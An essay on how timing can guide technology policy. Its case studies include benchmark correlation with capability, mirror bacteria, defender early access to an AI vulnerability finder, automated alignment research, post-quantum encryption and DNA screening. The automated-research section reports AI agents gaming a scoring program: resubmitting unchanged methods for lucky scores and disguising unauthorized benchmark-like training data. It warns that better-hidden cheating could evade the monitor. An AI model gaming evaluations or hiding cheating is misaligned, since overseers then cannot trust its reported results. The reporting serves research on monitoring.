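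The way researchers score a benchmark can matter as much as its subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the model's stated confidence and q is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, one always with 60% confidence and the other always with 90%. The first term is zero for both, but the second model has a better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.24, because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between language models' accuracy and their Brier scores. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

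They also found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would pass. Scores on older tests of whether a model can withstand misleading text were highly correlated with capability, but scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks were not, even though people give much the same reasons for studying both.

A low or negative correlation does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. The weapons test correlates with capability about as strongly as TruthfulQA does, but negatively. A developer could do well on it by making a model that knows very little. Some of the figures are also imprecise. With only 26 models, Discrim-Eval's correlation of 33% has a margin of error from roughly −6% to 64%, so it might belong on either side of the 40% line.

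Another objection is that correlation ignores how much the scores differ. If every model scores between 50% and 52% on a benchmark, their scores may rank them perfectly by capability even though larger models barely do better. A safety technique that raised the score to 80% would be a real advance. In a discussion under *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, one of the paper's authors tended to agree that such a benchmark is less open to abuse.

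A researcher can also avoid much of the problem by comparing a model with itself before and after a safety fix. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would survive once a benchmark became popular, because they had seen researchers in another area drift back to measures that reward general capability. More recently, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did follow it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They compared each model with its untrained version and rejected any fix that clearly lowered its scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This prevents a fix from making the model useless, but it would not catch a fix that made the model more capable, which someone applying the principle would also want to know about.

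Ren and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, and they advised researchers to repeat the analysis as training methods change. The procedure takes few enough resources to make this practical. Before spending two years on a safety problem, a researcher can check whether larger models already have less of it. If they do, the problem may disappear without the researcher's help, but if they have more of it, as with sycophancy in 2024, waiting makes the problem worse. Researchers would not get such specific advice from enthusiasm for safety alone.

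### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently agreed, with surprisingly little resistance, not to try to create mirror bacteria, which some of them had been working towards. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms.

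A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because its molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Viruses, antibodies and digestive enzymes work by fitting the shapes of other molecules, and they would fit mirror molecules badly, as a right hand fits a left glove. According to BBC Science Focus, viruses and other natural enemies might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and antibiotics might not work on it. It might also evade the immune systems of people, crops and wild animals. Biologists could therefore foresee the danger without making such a cell, as physicists had foreseen the danger of nuclear weapons before building one.

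The same feature might also limit the danger, since a mirror bacterium could have trouble digesting food made of ordinary molecules. But some nutrients have no left or right form, and according to a workshop summary from the US National Academies, cells that can live on them may be dangerous if they enter the environment. People can therefore be more confident that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe than about how likely one is.

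In December 2024 dozens of scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, they recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even in an experiment under the tightest security, and that funders refuse to pay for such research. Most scientists who had thought about mirror life had expected it to be harmless because it would interact little with ordinary life. After discussing the risks in more depth, many of the researchers who had been working towards creating it signed the warning.

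Some of the signatories said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that scientists' freedom to follow their curiosity had led to many unforeseen breakthroughs, including some in their own field. They still asked colleagues to give up this one line of work.

An article in Think Global Health reports that, as far as its authors know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, and that they know of no scientist who still has mirror life as a long-term goal. According to ECOticias, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to develop rules and clarify red lines.

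This is about as favourable a case as the principle is likely to get. The researchers could recognise the danger decades ahead, and the people who had to stop belonged to a small field with little money. The advice went against their ordinary professional reasons for continuing the work, and everyone could tell what it required. But the researchers were giving up very little, because no company was selling mirror bacteria and no patient was waiting for them. As with the bans on human cloning, low demand may explain much of the success.

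### Where to stop on the way to a mirror cell

Scientists agree much less about the research that would have to come before mirror bacteria. Mirror proteins could make good drugs, because the body's enzymes would break them down slowly. An article in Think Global Health supports continued work on them, but also says that progress on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells could together make mirror bacteria possible in the coming decades. Scientists at The Sainsbury Laboratory who advised on the risks to plants oppose restrictions on synthetic cell research, which they consider distinct from mirror bacteria and important for basic biology.

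These positions are compatible only if researchers can find a point at which to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a mirror bacterium takes six steps of five years each. If everyone stops before the last step, a laboratory that ignores the agreement needs five years to finish. Stopping before the last three steps raises that to fifteen years, which gives everyone else more time to notice the violation and prepare, but it also gives up any medical benefits from the fourth and fifth steps.

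In September 2025, *Nature* published a comment by the biologist Ting Zhu asking whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, and a news report on the growing debate. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists both ahead of meetings in Manchester and at the National Academies. Views differ on how soon anyone could build a mirror organism and on whether a moratorium should cover the earlier steps. The National Academies summary suggests mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that rules can protect useful research. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell, is one obvious place to draw a line between permitted and restricted work, because it would help chemists make drugs but also bring a living mirror cell much closer.

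The specialists who would have to enforce any such line disagree about the risk. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting of 125 people, many of whom work in university biosafety programmes or federal oversight. Some of those involved in the debate see mirror cells as an attractive platform for manufacturing or medicine, and others see them as a red line. The principle has given biologists clear advice about the last step, but for the earlier steps they need the same difficult estimates as a foundation considering a benchtop DNA printer.

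### Letting defenders go first

A laboratory that has already built a risky technology can sometimes still decide who uses it first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than to the public, so that they could fix their products before attackers had a similar tool.

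*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first update on the project, reports that after about a month its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated.

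Finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it and they install the repair. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had fixed 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports across all severities. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But maintainers are often volunteers, and several said they were badly overstretched. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The security company VulnCheck later found that repairs had risen to 421, but that Anthropic had still reported less than 10% of its findings to maintainers.

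Firms repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Someone who wants to extend the defenders' lead might therefore do more by paying open-source maintainers than by giving them a better tool for finding flaws.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, feared that attackers would benefit more than defenders because companies' patching procedures were too slow for so many new flaws. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports this warning and some sceptics' view that calling a model too dangerous to release was a marketing strategy. Both doubts were reasonable in April, when nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic.

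*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a later study from outside the company, used all publicly disclosed software flaws to compare large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian ones that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change.

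The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any fall in attacks. If firms disclose three times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by two thirds. The result counts against the fear that publishing more flaws would give attackers more to exploit, but it is weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. The comparison also assumes that the American firms would otherwise have followed the same trend as Chinese and Russian firms, which work under different laws and disclose flaws for different reasons.

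Mosk also found that the benefit partly spread to firms without access. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, found about half as many in the code of firms with access and moved some of their effort to other firms' software. Mosk still concludes that restricted access makes software security more unequal between countries. A hospital that uses software from a firm outside the programme has no head start, although an attack on it may do just as much harm.

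How long defenders kept their head start depends on the flaw. Anthropic said in May that publicly available models could already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, so defenders had little or no lead on ordinary flaws. In June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In September, less than five months after the programme's launch, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Defenders kept some advantage as long as both companies maintained such limits and no thief or less cautious developer gave attackers an equivalent model.

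Deciding who gets access to a model first meets the four conditions of guidance better than choosing a research project does. The company controls access completely, at least until a rival catches up, and it can draw up a list of recipients the same week. The advice can also conflict with the commercial incentive to sell a powerful model to everyone who will pay. But by building Mythos Preview, Anthropic also helped bring forward the danger it then protected its partners from. The early access was mostly a gain if other companies were only months behind, as Anthropic believed, but if they were years behind, the world might have been safer had Anthropic built the model later.

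### Assigning automated researchers

Human scientists are expensive to redirect, as Myers's estimates showed. A laboratory that uses AI systems as researchers can reassign them by changing their instructions, so it can divide its labour between safety and capabilities almost as easily as a foundation divides its budget.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such systems do useful safety work. They chose ten failures that already had benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, and tried them on one graphics processor for about 30 minutes at a time. A separate program scored each attempt by how far it moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and they could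 not copy a stronger model's answers.

The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and those chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Several of the failures, such as sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, resemble ones that Ren and colleagues had found persist in larger models, so this was probably a sensible use of the agents.

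The agents also beat 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method, on all seven failures that the humans worked on. The comparison was uneven, because the humans submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which makes a lucky high score more likely. Chen and colleagues therefore present the comparison mainly as evidence that agents can supply many ideas for people to refine. An agent costs about $4 an hour in computing fees, while they paid the humans $150 an hour.

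In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the score on the automated audit that produced these figures, while the released model also had to meet many requirements besides avoiding the ten failures. The early version had also already received some safety-related training.

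A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In some, the agent had tried to disguise unauthorized training data that imitated a benchmark. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they warn that a system that tried harder to hide its cheating might succeed.

Their main limitation is that the agents could work only on failures that someone already knew how to measure. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version dropped "Reliably" and added "Well-characterized", which describes the result better. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the harder work may go wrong even if the agents are honest. Much of safety research depends on judgements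 that are hard to check. If agents make the same subtle mistake throughout, people and other agents may miss it, and a laboratory may become confident that a dangerous system is safe.

This matters for the lead time because capability research usually gives quicker and clearer feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability research and safety research would each take people ten years. If agents do all the capability work ten times faster, it takes one year. If they do half of the safety work ten times faster but people still have to do the other half, it takes five and a half years. In a laboratory that splits its agents evenly, safety research would therefore finish four and a half years after capability research.

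Moving agents from capability research to safety research helps mainly by slowing capabilities. If the laboratory moves half of its capability agents and this doubles the speed of the automated safety work, it finishes the safety research only three months sooner, while its capability research takes two years instead of one. The laboratory loses much of this benefit if a competitor is close behind. It could gain more by having the same agents find better ways to check safety research, because every part of the work that people no longer have to do by hand saves years instead of months.

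## What governments can do with the principle

If anyone can use the principle in practice, governments should be able to, because they have more options than a laboratory, which can reassign only its own researchers. A government can pay for a technology before it is profitable, set a standard that every supplier has to meet, and decide who pays when a product does harm.

Governments can redirect a technology even by accident. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes how this happened with nuclear reactors. After the Second World War, reactors using heavy water were cheaper to run at first, and probably safer, than those using ordinary "light" water. But the US Navy wanted light-water reactors for its submarines, and private companies built power stations on the same design. That design improved while the others fell behind, and most of the world came to use it, with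 only Canada going a different way.

This kind of leverage does not show that the principle guides anyone, because people can describe almost any helpful subsidy or standard as differential technological development after the fact. The principle guided a decision only if officials would have decided differently had they expected the danger, or the protection against it, to arrive at a different time.

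### Paying for solar panels

The price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time total shipments double. After ten doublings, when total shipments have grown about a thousandfold, the price is about 11% of what it was. Price curves like this are common in industry, and Sandberg gives several reasons for them: workers gain experience, manufacturers standardise and redesign their products, and firms specialise. He also mentions survivorship bias, since people are more likely to draw curves for technologies that succeeded.

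A government can use the curve by subsidising panels that are still too expensive. Suppose the world has shipped 1 gigawatt of panels, they cost $5 a watt, and customers will pay only $1. If each doubling of total shipments cuts the price by 20% and governments pay the difference on every panel, the price reaches $1 after a little over seven doublings, at a total cost of about $64 billion. After that the industry needs no help. If each doubling cuts the price by only 15%, it takes almost ten doublings and costs about $288 billion. Nobody can be sure of the rate when the first panels go on sale, so a government that backs a substitute early must commit without knowing the total cost.

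Several governments made this bet on solar power. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of panels a high fixed price for their electricity for 20 years and added the cost to customers' bills. Chinese manufacturers built huge factories, at first mainly to supply European buyers, and China later became the largest market.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in price these policies caused. Subsidies increased sales, but so did falling prices, and research would have made panels somewhat cheaper even if fewer people had bought them. If the curve reflects cause and effect and subsidies caused only three of ten doublings, panels would cost about twice as much without them. If subsidies caused all ten, panels would cost more than nine times as much. Sandberg thinks competition and a shared belief in clean technology are rarely strong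 enough on their own.

The principle describes this history well but didn't guide it. Germany passed its law two years before Bostrom named the idea. Sandberg notes that the early supporters of clean energy worried more about fossil fuels running out than about pollution and climate change, which became strong motives later. Economists also argue for such subsidies without relying on the principle, because early buyers pay for improvements that benefit everyone else. Low-emission technology, the model case for Sandbrink and colleagues, is therefore good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show that the principle has helped a government choose.

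### What a technology has to be like to solve the problem

Solar power also suited the problem unusually well. Sandberg reports three conditions, from Sarewitz and Nelson, under which technology is likely to solve a human problem. The technology should act directly on the problem, give results that few people dispute, and already exist in a standardised form that research can improve. The third condition matters because entirely new tools may take too long, fail, or be too specialised to spread.

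Anyone can measure what a solar panel costs and how much electricity it produces, and engineers already had the silicon cell to improve. The panel acts less directly on the cause of climate change, because it reduces emissions only if somebody burns less coal or gas as a result. If people use more electricity instead, or still need gas plants at night, some of the benefit is lost.

An ordinary vaccine does better. It produces immunity in the person who receives it, and researchers can count how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill in a trial. When a familiar virus mutates, manufacturers can often adapt a vaccine they already know how to make.

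A vaccine against any virus that someone might build is much less promising by these standards. Researchers cannot test it on people exposed to a virus that does not exist, so they would have to rely on antibody measurements or animal experiments, and other experts could reasonably dispute the results. They also have no standard product to improve. A government need not give up on broad vaccines, but these problems suggest that it should first pay to make existing vaccines work against more strains, or to shorten the time between identifying a new virus and vaccinating people against it. Both projects have a technical core to build on, and officials can check after two years whether they are working.

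### Changing encryption before anyone can break it

Two computers that have never been in contact can agree on a secret key over an open network. The usual methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time but that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. Nobody is known to have such a computer yet, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one exists.

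The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years secrets must be kept, y the number of years it takes to change the encryption, and z the number of years until a code-breaking computer exists. If x + y > z, some secrets will come out too early.

For example, if secrets have to last 10 years, migration takes 8 and the computer is 15 years away, the lead time z − x − y is minus three years. The state is 3 years late even though it finishes the migration 7 years before anyone can break the old encryption. Messages that it sends with the old encryption in years 5 to 8 have to stay secret until years 15 to 18, but the computer arrives in year 15.

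A state should plan for the uncertainty in z as well as its best guess. If the best guess is 15 years, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of five years, the chance of being late in this example is about 73%. To reduce that chance to 10%, x + y would have to be at most 8.6 years. That is impossible for secrets that must be kept for ten years, even if migration were instant. The state can still reduce the damage by first migrating the systems that hold its longest-lasting secrets.

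A migration requires replacements, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on for ten years. It published its first three final standards in August 2024. One, ML-KEM, is a method for agreeing on keys. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or released a piece of software. SLH-DSA is slower and produces larger signatures, but it relies on different mathematics, so people could fall back on it if somebody broke ML-DSA.

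A public standard is useful here because most buyers cannot tell strong encryption from weak. Sandberg warns that a protective technology may have appealing substitutes that do not reduce the risk, and a company could easily sell software as “quantum-safe” when it was not.

### American deadlines

President Trump's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), calls for federal agencies to use the new methods for agreeing on keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and for signatures by the end of 2031. The extra year for signatures makes sense because an attacker needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so x is usually close to zero.

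The order gave the White House budget office (OMB) 90 days to issue instructions, and OMB issued them in two days. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives agencies until 22 October to submit their plans. Agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 mainly on finding and assessing their systems, then run trials and move the priority systems, and move the rest by 2035. The priorities are systems whose failure would do the most damage and data that will still be sensitive in 2030. Agencies must also identify systems that cannot run the new encryption, and replace or retire those first.

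OMB thinks the computer could arrive within the next decade. If it does, some secrets will be exposed even if every agency meets these deadlines. The table shows how many years a message would stay secret if an agency sent it with the old encryption just before the deadline.

| | Deadline for new encryption | Computer arrives at end of 2035 | Computer arrives at end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority systems | End of 2030 | 5 years | 10 years |
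| Remaining systems | End of 2035 | 0 years | 5 years |

Nothing can protect messages that an adversary has already copied. For those, the state can only hope that the computer comes late.

OMB also asks agencies to make their systems "cryptographically agile", meaning that they can change the encryption again without much disruption. This reduces y for any future migration, whatever the reason. Agencies may also combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. OMB warns that this is complicated and expensive, and recommends that agencies weigh it carefully as a stopgap.

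OMB issued its instructions about ten months late, since a 2022 law had required them within a year of the final standards. An agency must first list all the cryptography it uses, a task FedTech (2026) calls “deceptively simple”. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* reports that agencies have started to deploy the new encryption, but that a senior adviser at the General Services Administration still sees large differences in their progress.

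National security systems have a separate timetable. According to Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program*, the National Security Agency wants old equipment out by 2030 and the whole migration finished by 2035. Some of these systems presumably hold information that must stay secret for decades, so x alone may be larger than z for them.

The European Union's dates are similar. Its roadmap recommends that member states begin national strategies by the end of 2026, migrate critical infrastructure by 2030 and finish by 2035, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Clock Is Ticking*.

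Sandberg calls post-quantum encryption “one clear example” of differential technological development, and in this case timing determines the decision. An agency that considered only current attacks would spend the money on ordinary security, because no attacker is known to have a quantum computer that can break current encryption. An agency that also considers when the danger is expected can decide which systems to change and how soon. The case meets the other conditions of guidance too, since the new encryption clearly lowers this risk and an agency controls its own systems. But officials did not need the principle to reach this decision, and Mosca's inequality was more informative because it gave them a number to calculate.

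On the day he signed the encryption order, President Trump signed another to promote American quantum computing. *White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* (Willrich, 2026) describes both. The government is therefore speeding up both the move to new encryption and the technology that makes it necessary. If the second order brings the code-breaking computer forward by two years and the first shortens the migration by one, the lead time shrinks by a year. That may be worth accepting, since quantum computers could help develop drugs and new materials. However, anyone applying the principle would want an estimate of both effects before signing.

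### Screening orders for DNA

In a 2024 framework, the US government told scientists with federal grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research then called for a revision of the framework. Because the rule relied on grant money, it did not cover customers without federal grants.

Partial coverage is a much bigger problem for DNA screening than for encryption. If an agency moves 90% of its messages to quantum-resistant encryption, those messages are safe from a quantum computer even if the rest are not. But if nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, a customer who knows which one doesn't can order from it, so everyone is still at risk.

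Even universal screening leaves gaps if suppliers do not tell each other about the orders they refuse. If nine suppliers each independently catch 95% of dangerous orders, an attacker who tries all nine has a 37% chance of getting at least one order through. That chance would be far lower if the first supplier to refuse an order warned the others. Governments could therefore require suppliers to report refused orders, which might do more good than raising each supplier's success rate from 95% to 96%.

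Sandberg also thinks suppliers need to do more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens. A government could encourage this by having testers submit disguised dangerous sequences and approving only suppliers that catch nearly all of them. Suppliers would be free to invent better methods, and the government could make the test harder as attackers found new ways to evade screening.

People can already buy DNA by post, so governments have reason to want orders screened even without the principle. The principle adds guidance mainly for benchtop DNA printers. No supplier sees what their users print, so governments have to require built-in screening before the machines spread.

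### Who should pay for unexpected harm

Governments had a fairly clear idea of the dangers that solar panels, encryption and DNA screening address. With a technology such as AI, they often have to write rules before anyone knows what harm it will do. Economists who have built formal models of this problem mostly advise against choosing a winning technology in advance.

In Gans's model, two versions of a general-purpose technology, A and B, compete. Some industries benefit more from A and others from B. In each of two periods, scientists decide which version to work on, and a success raises that version's benefit by a fixed amount. Either version may be harmful, but people can discover this only by using it. The more industries use a version without trouble, the safer it seems. For example, if a version has a 50% chance of being harmful and half of all industries use it without any sign of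 harm, the chance falls to a third. Gans assumes that the harm is at least as large as the benefit of one improvement, but smaller than the benefit of two.

Gans finds that a government should sometimes move scientists toward a version of a technology after it proves harmful. Suppose each improvement is worth 10 and the harm from a harmful version is 12. Scientists have improved A once, and it has proved harmful. They have not yet managed to improve B, which has a 30% chance of being harmful. Improving A again would make it worth 20 − 12 = 8, while improving B would give it an expected value of 10 − 3.6 = 6.4, so most scientists should work on A. If the harm were 18, the values would be 2 for A and 4.6 for B, and most should work on B.

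This result counts against the view that the principle always favours the less harmful technology. But Gans adds up benefits and harms of similar size and gives no extra weight to catastrophes. His model also supports the principle in one situation. If scientists have improved both versions once and only A has proved harmful, more of them should work on B than on A. Without regulation they would split equally, because neither they nor their customers pay for the harm.

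Gans then compares four ways for a government to respond to proven harm. A ban on research does worst because it stops scientists from improving A but lets companies keep using the existing, harmful version. A ban on using A does better because it prevents that harm, and scientists lose interest in A anyway when nobody can buy it. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, since companies can return to A if it improves enough to be worth the tax.

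Liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens, does at least as well as the tax because it gives companies that use B a reason to consider its possible dangers. The tax gives them no such reason, since Gans assumes that the government can tax only proven harm.

All of this depends on someone being able to pay for the harm. Gans shows that if a company's penalty is limited to the value that the technology produced, companies may use an unproven technology too much. The problem would be far worse with an engineered pandemic, because no company could compensate the families of 20 million victims, and a court might never find out who made the virus. Gans writes that the case for bans becomes stronger if the harm is greater than the benefit of two improvements. His ranking is therefore useful for ordinary harms, but not a good argument against restricting the technologies that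 Bostrom worried about.

### Limits that change with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. Unlike liability, it works before any harm occurs and does not depend on what the firm can pay.

A small example shows why it can help. A firm wants to install a technology at 100 sites and can never remove it. The technology has a 70% chance of being good. If it is good, each site brings society 1 a year of benefit, and if it is bad, each site does 2 a year of harm. The firm gets the full benefit but bears only half the harm. Using the technology at ten sites for one year is enough to reveal whether it is good.

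If the firm installs all 100 sites now, society's expected gain over two years is 20. If the firm starts with ten and adds the other 90 only after good news, the expected gain is 65. But the firm expects 80 for itself from the fast plan and 71 from the slow one, so it will choose the fast plan unless someone stops it. A regulator can solve this by limiting the firm to ten sites in the first year, provided it then raises the limit after good news and keeps it after bad news.

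The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the project with its own information. In the model, the firm faces no penalty for going as fast as the limit allows. It should get no reward either, because a reward might persuade it to keep expanding after it had privately learned something worrying.

The example works only because ten sites are enough to reveal the danger without causing much harm. If a single site could start a pandemic, the right limit might be zero, which is a ban.

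These models give more support to deciding in advance how to respond to evidence than to deciding in advance which technology to develop. Gans divides scientists equally between the two versions at the start because nobody yet has a reason to favour either. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider only one technology, so their main result cannot be used to decide which of two should come first.

A government could tie the limit on a risky technology directly to progress on the protection against it. For example, it could let companies sell only 100 benchtop DNA printers a year until testers had repeatedly failed to get a disguised virus sequence past the built-in check. Companies that wanted to sell more would have to improve the check, and the government would not have to predict when it would be ready. The rule itself would require a reliable check before wider sales. This is about as specific as the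 principle's advice gets. An ordinary safety test, which might cover only the printer's wiring and chemicals, would not lead to the same rule.

### When rival states do the opposite

A common objection is that one country's careful choices achieve little if its rivals choose differently. This objection is more serious for some policies than for others.

This problem is least serious for solar panels, because competition makes the policy more effective. Chinese manufacturers drove many German ones out of business, which hurt Germany's hopes of building an industry but made panels cheaper everywhere. When one country stops buying coal, coal gets cheaper, and other countries can undo part of the benefit by burning it. To do so, they would still have to pass up solar power, which costs less each year.

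Migrating to new encryption protects American messages whether or not rivals adopt it, and no matter who builds a quantum computer. A rival could build one sooner, but that is a reason for other states to migrate faster. It is also a reason to doubt that the United States would gain much time by slowing its own quantum research.

Secrets that two countries share are only as safe as the weaker country's encryption. The White House therefore wants the State Department to encourage foreign governments and industries to adopt NIST's algorithms. US intelligence agencies may be less enthusiastic, because better encryption abroad makes other countries' messages harder to read. Spying is a clear example of the zero-sum contests in which Sandberg expects the principle to fail.

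Rivals are a much greater problem for DNA screening, since an attacker can order from a supplier in a country without rules and release a virus anywhere. A government can require its own scientists to buy from approved suppliers, and approve foreign companies only if they screen every order. If the market is large enough, this gives foreign suppliers a commercial reason to cooperate. It has no effect on suppliers that sell only to customers elsewhere, so an international agreement would help most with those suppliers.

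Liability and speed limits are both weak when a company can move its work abroad. Gans leaves international coordination for future research, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set a limit and how to enforce it. Governments have some influence over foreign companies that want to sell to their citizens. A country could refuse to import any DNA printer without a built-in check, and a manufacturer might then find it cheaper to put the check in every machine than to make two versions. A government has no such influence over a technology that does its damage without being sold across a border, such as an AI system that a foreign developer uses privately. The government would then need an agreement with the other state, or a defence that works whatever that state does.
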